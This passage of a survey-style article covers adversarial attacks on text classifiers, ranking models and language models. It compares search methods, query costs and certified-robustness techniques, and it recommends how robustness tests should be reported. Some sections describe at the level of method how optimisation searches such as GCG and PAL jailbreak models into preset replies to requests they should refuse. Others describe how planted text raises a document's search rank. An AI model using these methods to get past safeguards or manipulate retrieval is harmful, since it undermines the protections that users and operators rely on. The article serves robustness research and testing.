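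Yes-or-no answers make this training slow because most attempts get the same reward. If one rewrite in 100 succeeds, about 90 per cent of ten-attempt batches will contain no success for the generator to learn from. Bethany and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning for this reason.

In Bigdeli and colleagues' method, CRAFT, a language model writes sentences that might raise a document's rank, inserts them at different places, and revises them based on how the attacked ranking model responds. The researchers then train a language model on these examples, and train it further to prefer the versions that raised the rank more. The trained model can produce an altered document in one pass with no further queries. The researchers report that CRAFT raised ranks more than earlier attacks on three standard benchmarks and also worked on several other kinds of ranking model.

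CRAFT makes no queries during an attack, but its training relied on many answers from the attacked model, which a count of queries per attack would leave out. If training takes Q queries and an ordinary search takes q queries per text, a generator that needs none after training saves queries only when the attacker alters more than Q/q texts. For example, with 100,000 training queries and 200 per search, the attacker would have to alter more than 500 texts. Training on a surrogate would avoid the training queries, but the attacks might then fail to transfer to the attacked model. The calculation assumes that the attacked model stays the same, since an update could force the attacker to train the generator again.

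## What fair comparisons show, and what a failed search proves

Besides counting every query, a fair comparison has to hold every search to the same constraints, because a search with looser constraints looks better than it is.

Yoo and colleagues avoided this problem by running every search in the same three feasible sets. In each set, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the whole text had to stay close in meaning to the original. The strict set also required a similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its substitute. The other two took substitutes from WordNet or HowNet and had no such threshold. The table gives success rates and average queries for attacks on BERT with Yelp reviews, without a limit on queries:

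| Search | Strict set | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 29.9%, 61 queries | 53.9%, 118 | 72.3%, 279 |
| Greedy, words ranked first | 33.2%, 187 | 55.3%, 232 | 92.3%, 344 |
| Genetic | 37.6%, 5,098 | 62.1%, 8,257 | 89.3%, 11,015 |
| Full greedy | 39.5%, 810 | 63.2%, 1,480 | 93.2%, 3,668 |
| Beam of width 8 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 95.6%, 19,810 |
| Particle swarm (PSO) | 47.2%, 20,279 | 74.9%, 28,971 | 96.6%, 62,346 |

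When PSO and the random-order search use the same set, PSO is 24 percentage points ahead. But someone presenting the random-order search as a new method could make it seem 25 points more successful than PSO, with about one seventieth of the queries, by testing it with HowNet and comparing it with PSO's result in the strict set. Published comparisons have had similar problems. Yoo and colleagues point out that Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the genetic attack although the two attacks used different language models to filter candidates.

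The feasible set also affects how much a better search can add. In the strict set, PSO succeeds on 14 more reviews per hundred than ranking, and each extra success takes about 144,000 queries. With HowNet, ranking already succeeds on 92 per cent of reviews, and each extra success from PSO takes about 1.4 million queries. Across nearly all their tests, Yoo and colleagues found that PSO used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search for an average gain of 1.2 percentage points.

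With small query budgets, ranking did best on reviews, but beam search and full greedy search overtook it with larger ones. The paper recommends ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or PSO otherwise.

### How little searching a strict set needs

Some of these successes need hardly any search. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, tested several very simple methods against BERT. One goes through the words in random order, tries a single random substitute for each, and keeps it if the score improves. Another always tries the permitted substitute that is least similar to the original word. A third is like the first but goes through the text repeatedly. These are the results on single-sentence film reviews, in Yoo and colleagues' strict set and with no constraints:

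| Search | Strict set | No constraints | Words changed, no constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random substitute per word | 11.5%, 5 queries | 68.3%, 12 queries | 50.6% |
| Least similar substitute | 12.3%, 5 | 78.3%, 11 | 27.1% |
| Random substitutes, repeated | 17.3%, 15 | 98.7%, 16 | 37.5% |
| Greedy, words ranked first | 17.8%, 30 | 99.6%, 154 | 16.6% |
| Full greedy | 20.6%, 35 | 100%, 1,112 | 9.2% |
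| Particle swarm (PSO) | 22.0%, 2,456 | 100%, 4,010 | 10.5% |

In the strict set, repeated random substitution came within five percentage points of PSO's success rate with less than 1 per cent of the queries. However, unlike the other methods, it could change the same word more than once, so its feasible set was somewhat larger. A single random pass, which followed the same rules as PSO, succeeded about half as often as PSO.

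Without constraints, nearly every method succeeded, but repeated random substitution changed four times as many words as full greedy search. Careful searching therefore mainly reduced the number of words changed. Many of the reviews that random substitution altered heavily had probably changed in meaning.

The strict set leaves few altered texts to search. Berger and colleagues counted the substitutes that met the 0.9 threshold in a collection of 65,713 words and found an average of 0.72 per word, or 2.63 for words that had any, which implies that only about 27 per cent of the words had a substitute. If five words in a 20-word text have three substitutes each and the rest have none, there are 4^5 − 1 = 1,023 altered texts, compared with 3.7 × 10^15 if every word has five substitutes. The other constraints rule out some of those 1,023.

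With so few substitutes, ranking can even waste queries. On SNLI sentence pairs, full greedy search succeeded on 19.9 per cent with an average of 7 queries. Ranking succeeded on 19.6 per cent but averaged 26 queries, because it tests every word, including those the attacker can't replace.

Berger and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for comparing searches because the models are too easy to mislead and the constraints too strict. The WordNet results suggest a better test, since success rates there range from 54 to 75 per cent and a good search can score measurably higher than the others.

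### Comparisons with equal computing power

Query counts are less useful for comparing black-box searches with those that use gradients, because calculating a gradient also takes computing power. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) instead gave 14 searches the same limit on computation. Each search looked for a short text that would make a language model give a preset reply to a request it should refuse. The 180 tasks combined four open-weight models (8 to 26 billion parameters), 15 requests and three random starting points.

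For each task, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the searches from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss they reached, which measures how unlikely the model is to give the required reply. They then averaged the ranks:

| Search | Uses gradients | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | Yes | About 3 |
| MAC | Yes | About 3.5 |
| GCG, a standard choice in safety tests | Yes | About 4.5 |
| RAL | No | About 5 |

RAL is a version of PAL that uses random numbers in place of the gradient. Mean ranks had to differ by more than 1.48 to be statistically distinguishable, and RAL and GCG were closer than that, so they performed roughly the same. RAL ranked about two places below PAL, so the gradient probably still helps, although PAL also tests more candidates at each step.

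RAL still needs the model's output scores for the tokens of the required reply, while many services return only text. It may also need far more queries than the 1,000 in *OASIS*. The computing limit was roughly enough for one standard run of GCG, which tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. A gradient-free search could make a similar number of queries with the same computing power.

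Ranked by performance, the searches came out in a similar order when Ben-Tov and Sharif used them to make a planted passage rank highly in a search engine. The order depended more on the computing limit, and at a thirtieth of the full limit it agreed only moderately with the order at the full limit. Searches that build a text token by token did relatively well at low limits, but some of them finished before using a tenth of the full limit.

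Comparing searches by running time alone can also be misleading, because the same algorithm can run much faster in one implementation than in another. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their own implementation of GCG with another widely used one. With the same settings, both reached about the same loss, but one took 60 minutes on average and the other 149.

A method combining features of PAL and MAC had the best mean rank of all, but its lead over the two originals was not statistically significant.

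*Claudini* describes AI agents that design searches in a similar way. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, received 33 existing methods with their results, then wrote and tested new ones over 100 experiments. The task was to find 15 input tokens that make a model return 10 randomly chosen tokens. Random targets prevent a search from relying on familiar phrases. The agent's methods could use gradients, so the results don't show how well it would design black-box searches.

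For comparison, the researchers used Bayesian optimisation to tune the settings of 25 existing methods. The agent beat the best of these by its sixth experiment, and its 82nd version reached a tenth of that method's loss. The agent's methods also did better on new random targets, where much of the improvement from tuning was lost.

Most of the agent's progress came from recombining parts of existing methods and changing their settings. Its few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search gets stuck. An agent that started with GCG alone, plus internet access, reduced the loss only to 2.12, compared with 0.12 for one that started with all 33 methods. By the paper's definition of loss, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 12 and 89 per cent for the whole required sequence.

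This task also has a known kind of solution, which is to ask the model to repeat the ten tokens. The input can be longer than the required output, so it has room for this request. A search that fails at the task has therefore missed a solution. Of the agents tested, only GPT-5.5 found this approach.

### What success and failure prove

A feasible candidate that misleads the model proves the model has a weakness, no matter how the attacker found it. Anyone with access to the same model can usually confirm it with one query. A failed search proves only that the candidates it submitted did not succeed.

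Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, tested FinBERT, a model that classifies the sentiment of financial text, on paraphrases of 185 sentences, typically about 35 for each. When they tried four random paraphrases per sentence, at least one changed the model's answer for about 11 per cent of the sentences. Trying 25 raised this to 31 per cent, and trying all of them raised it to 39 per cent. A tester who stopped after four would have found no such paraphrase for about 89 per cent of the sentences, although at least 39 per cent of all 185 had one.

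A long run of failures does say something about the search itself. If it succeeds on a share p of inputs, the chance that it fails on n independent inputs is (1 − p)^n. With confidence 1 − δ, n failures and no successes therefore imply that

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

If a search fails on all 100 inputs tested, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate on similar inputs is at most about 3 per cent. This bound applies only to that search, so a better one might find weaknesses in far more of the inputs.

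The formula also applies to random candidates for a single text. If 5,000 random draws all fail, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.06 per cent of the candidates mislead the model. For the 20-word text with 3.7 × 10^15 altered versions, about two trillion could still mislead it.

A failed search would be stronger evidence if every feasible text had a close neighbour among the candidates and the model's scores changed little between neighbours. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive such a condition, but it assumes that small changes in meaning are continuous and have linear effects. The number of candidates it requires also grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the text can vary. With 32 such ways, halving the distance between neighbours would take more than four billion times as many candidates.

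### Checking every candidate

If the feasible set is small enough, a tester can submit every candidate. If no candidate misleads the model, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the tester has proved that the text is safe within that set. Label-only feedback is enough for this, but the number of candidates grows quickly. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, counted 2,951 versions of one seven-word sentence with up to three typos, even though each typo could only replace a character with one nearby on the keyboard.

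A tester who has the model's weights can instead calculate a certified bound, a limit that the score cannot exceed for any candidate. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains how to do this with intervals. The tester finds the lowest and highest numerical values among each word's permitted forms, then works out the range of values that each layer of the network could produce from those inputs. The tester needs to check each word's synonyms only once, without going through their combinations.

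Suppose the attacker can't change d in the four-word example. Then the target score T is at most 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.40. The original class scores 0.50, so this one calculation proves that the target class cannot win for any of the eight candidates.

If the attacker can also change d, taking the highest value of each term separately gives

0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0 + 0.45 = 0.85.

The true maximum is 0.80. The bound is too high because it keeps d in the term −0.05d but replaces it in 0.45cd. If the original class scored 0.82, the target class could never score higher, but this bound would not prove it. Failing to certify a text therefore does not prove that the model has a weakness.

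Attacks and certificates together give a range for a model's worst-case accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly, a search finds changes that cause errors on 270 of those, and a certificate proves that no allowed change causes an error on 450. The model's worst-case accuracy is then between 45 and 63 per cent, with the other 180 texts undecided. A better search or a tighter bound would settle some of these.

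Intervals for each word also allow every word to change at once, which can make the bound much too loose if the attacker may make only three changes. Huang and colleagues account for this limit by working in the model's numerical representation. There, the effect of three changes is the sum of the effects of each one, which equals the average of three effects that are each three times as large. They therefore multiply the effect of every single change by three and bound the region between the resulting points. This region includes every text with up to three changes, plus many points that match no real text. Their method needs about two runs through the network instead of 2,951. They also trained networks to make the bounds tighter.

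Their networks were small, and even small networks can have low certified accuracy. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) calculate an upper limit on how much a single edit can change a convolutional network's scores. For example, if one edit can narrow the gap between the top two classes by at most 0.4, a text with a gap of 1.0 is safe against two edits but not certified against three. The method needs only one run of the network and is about 10,000 times faster than earlier approaches. On news stories, it certified correct answers for 38.80 per cent of texts against one edit and 13.93 per cent against two.

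### Certificates from random copies

Randomised smoothing works without the model's weights, which makes it practical for large language models. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common answer. The robustness guarantee applies only to answers chosen this way, so the model's owner has to use the same procedure in practice as in testing.

Suppose each copy keeps s of the text's n words and hides the rest. If an attacker changes d words, the share of copies that hide all of them is

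C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. These copies are identical for the original and altered texts, so the attacker can affect only the remaining share, Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

For a 20-word text with four words kept in each copy, Δ is 20 per cent for one change, 37 per cent for two and 51 per cent for three. If there are two classes and 90 per cent of the original copies are classified correctly, at least 53 per cent still are after two changes. After three changes, the share could fall to 39 per cent, so the certificate covers only two.

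The calculation does not depend on which words the attacker uses or how many substitutes are available. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses the same property to avoid checking individual text changes. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends smoothing to insertions and deletions. For a given number of edits, its guarantee is weakest when all of them are substitutions.

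A classifier that receives only four words in 20 may often be wrong, and keeping more words gives the attacker more influence. Estimating the vote also takes many runs, usually about 2,000 per input according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), so a test on 1,000 texts would take two million. Because the copies are a random sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

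Other methods replace words instead of hiding them. *SAFER* (2020) runs the model on copies with random word substitutions. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) fills hidden positions with words similar to the originals, to make the copies easier for a language model to read. But if an attacker changes a word, its replacements may change too, even in copies that leave out the word itself. The simple count above is then not enough to prove the guarantee. *CluCERT* multiplies Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 representing how stable the replacements are, so its certificate also depends on getting that factor right.

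The method first uses a language model to shorten each text to its most important words, and the certificate covers changes to that shortened version. An attacker who changes the full text might also affect which words the language model keeps.

Certificates also don't cover changes outside the feasible set. *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes networks trained with interval bounds to withstand word substitutions, which still failed on other changes to syntax and meaning.

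### When a failed attack is called a certificate

Researchers sometimes report failed attacks as certificates. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7 per cent for a convolutional network that sorts Yahoo questions by topic. This figure is the network's accuracy under a PSO attack on 1,000 questions that it had classified correctly before the attack. PSO failed on most of these questions, but altered versions that the network would misclassify may still exist.

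Bouri and colleagues' training method penalises networks whose output changes steeply or whose steepness changes quickly. It builds on *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), which introduced GBM, a method that penalises steepness alone. Bouri and colleagues also derive a bound that could certify individual texts, but its first term already limits how much the output can change, so the second term they add makes the bound looser.

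The comparison with GBM also has a problem, because the two figures may not measure the same thing. The new network classifies only 63.3 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, so keeping 90.7 per cent of those correct under attack would give an accuracy of about 57 per cent over all questions. GBM's accuracy under the same attack is 67.3 per cent. Every rival's accuracy is lower under attack than on ordinary questions, which suggests that the rivals' figures may already cover all questions. If so, the new method did worse than GBM on this test, although it appears to be 23.4 percentage points better.

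### What a robustness test should report

Testers should list the permitted changes, every threshold and the tools that measured similarity or grammar, because the same search succeeded on 33 per cent of Yelp reviews in one feasible set and 92 per cent in another. The average number of substitutes per word is also useful, because it shows how much choice the search had. Testers should report success rates with the number of attempted inputs and the model's ordinary accuracy, so that readers can convert between the two kinds of percentage in the Yahoo example.

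Testers should say exactly what feedback the attacker received, because "black-box" covers everything from a single label to the score of every token in a required reply. They should also say whether the attacker used a surrogate model and what data it was trained on.

Attack methods can rank differently at different query budgets, so it is better to report success rates at several budgets than at one, and to list separately any queries used to train or choose the attack. Random search over the same feasible set is a useful baseline. When an attack fails, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend describing the search that failed instead of calling the model robust.

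A test of a defence should include attacks designed specifically to beat it. Otherwise the defence can look almost perfect, as the perplexity filter did until the researchers adapted their attacks to it. If a service combines a classifier with a filter and limits on suspicious accounts, the tester should attack the whole system and record which part stopped each attempt.

Finally, human readers should check a random sample of the successful texts, along with some originals for comparison. Testers should publish the questions they asked and how often readers gave the correct label. In the example with 1,000 texts, suppose readers check all 270 successes and reject 54 because the meaning has changed. Confirmed weaknesses fall to 216, and the upper limit on worst-case accuracy rises from 63 to 68.4 per cent. The 54 rejected cases become undecided, because the search stopped at an invalid candidate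 and may have missed a valid one.
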